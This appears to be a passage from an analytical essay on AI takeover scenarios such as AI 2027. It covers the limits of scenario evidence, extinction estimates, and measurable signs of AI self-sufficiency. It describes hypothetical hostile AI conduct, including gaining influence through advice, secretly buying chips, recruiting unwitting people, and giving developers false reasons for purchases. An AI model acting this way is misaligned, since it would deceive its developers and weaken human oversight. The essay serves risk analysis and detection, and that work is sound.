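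The argument is convincing about incentives but much less informative about speed. It also applies to Plan A, where people live on a dividend that the government could in principle stop paying. The plan relies on trustworthy AI advisers to help voters and politicians make better decisions. Astral Codex Ten calls this part of the plan, in which AI solves most of society's problems, a "pleasant fantasy".

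### How much a scenario can prove

A good scenario shows that each step can follow from the one before. Writing one forces authors to notice gaps, such as an AI that kills the electricians it depends on before it has robots to replace them. *AI 2027* and the book both avoid this mistake. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses scenarios for a similar purpose. It combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures, each meant to be internally coherent.

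A scenario's coherence is weak evidence that it will happen. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. Vivid details make a scenario easier to believe, although each added detail makes it less likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2027 as one of many possible futures. The year in its title was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the explosion in AI research, which had already moved to 2028 by the time they published it.

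The ending of a takeover scenario can be much more likely than the particular events that lead to it, because other routes may lead to the same ending. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this point when they compare it to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. Predictions can work this way, but chess programs have beaten people many times, and no AI has taken over the world. Confidence in a takeover has to come from separate arguments about what goals AI systems will have and what they will be able to do. Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI literally causing human extinction at between 10% and 30%. This estimate is their judgement, and the scenario can't confirm it.

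Scenarios can help show which assumptions matter. If robots good enough to run an economy arrived in 2045 instead of 2028, human extinction in *AI 2027* would be delayed by many years. People would still lose control in December 2027, because the AI Agent-5 gains its influence by giving advice. If officials had refused to rely on that advice, the takeover might have failed however many robots there were. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, slow progress in robotics would leave the AI Sable dependent on people for longer and give them more time to discover it.

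### Signs of growing independence

Cotra would ask whether the people AI production needs must have expertise of their own, as well as how many people it needs. AI production could stop needing experts long before it stops needing people. A thousand lithography engineers would have a lot of leverage over an AI system that didn't understand their machines. The AI could quickly replace anyone who refused to carry boxes as directed through an earpiece, so a thousand workers doing that job would have much less leverage.

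She would also watch AI systems themselves for steps towards self-sufficiency. A hostile system might, for example, secretly buy chips and spare parts, argue for data centres with their own power stations, or recruit people who didn't know who was paying them. It might also steer a company towards robots that the system could update remotely.

Most of these steps would look like normal business. Companies already want reliable power and more robots, so a rise in automation is poor evidence that an AI system has hostile aims. Concealment would be much better evidence, such as a purchase that no person had approved or a model giving its developers false reasons for a purchase. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones are public, and almost nobody objects to them, because they are expected to bring jobs and weapons.

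Cotra doesn't expect a clear moment when AI becomes self-sufficient. She thinks there will probably be a period when robots are everywhere, people still do scattered jobs throughout the chain, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Operators could reduce this uncertainty by keeping everyone out of a data centre or a section of a chip factory for a week, and recording what stopped working and whether the machines fixed it. Each drill would measure *H*, the loss from removing the people, at one site. Repeating the drills every year would show how quickly human workers were losing their leverage.
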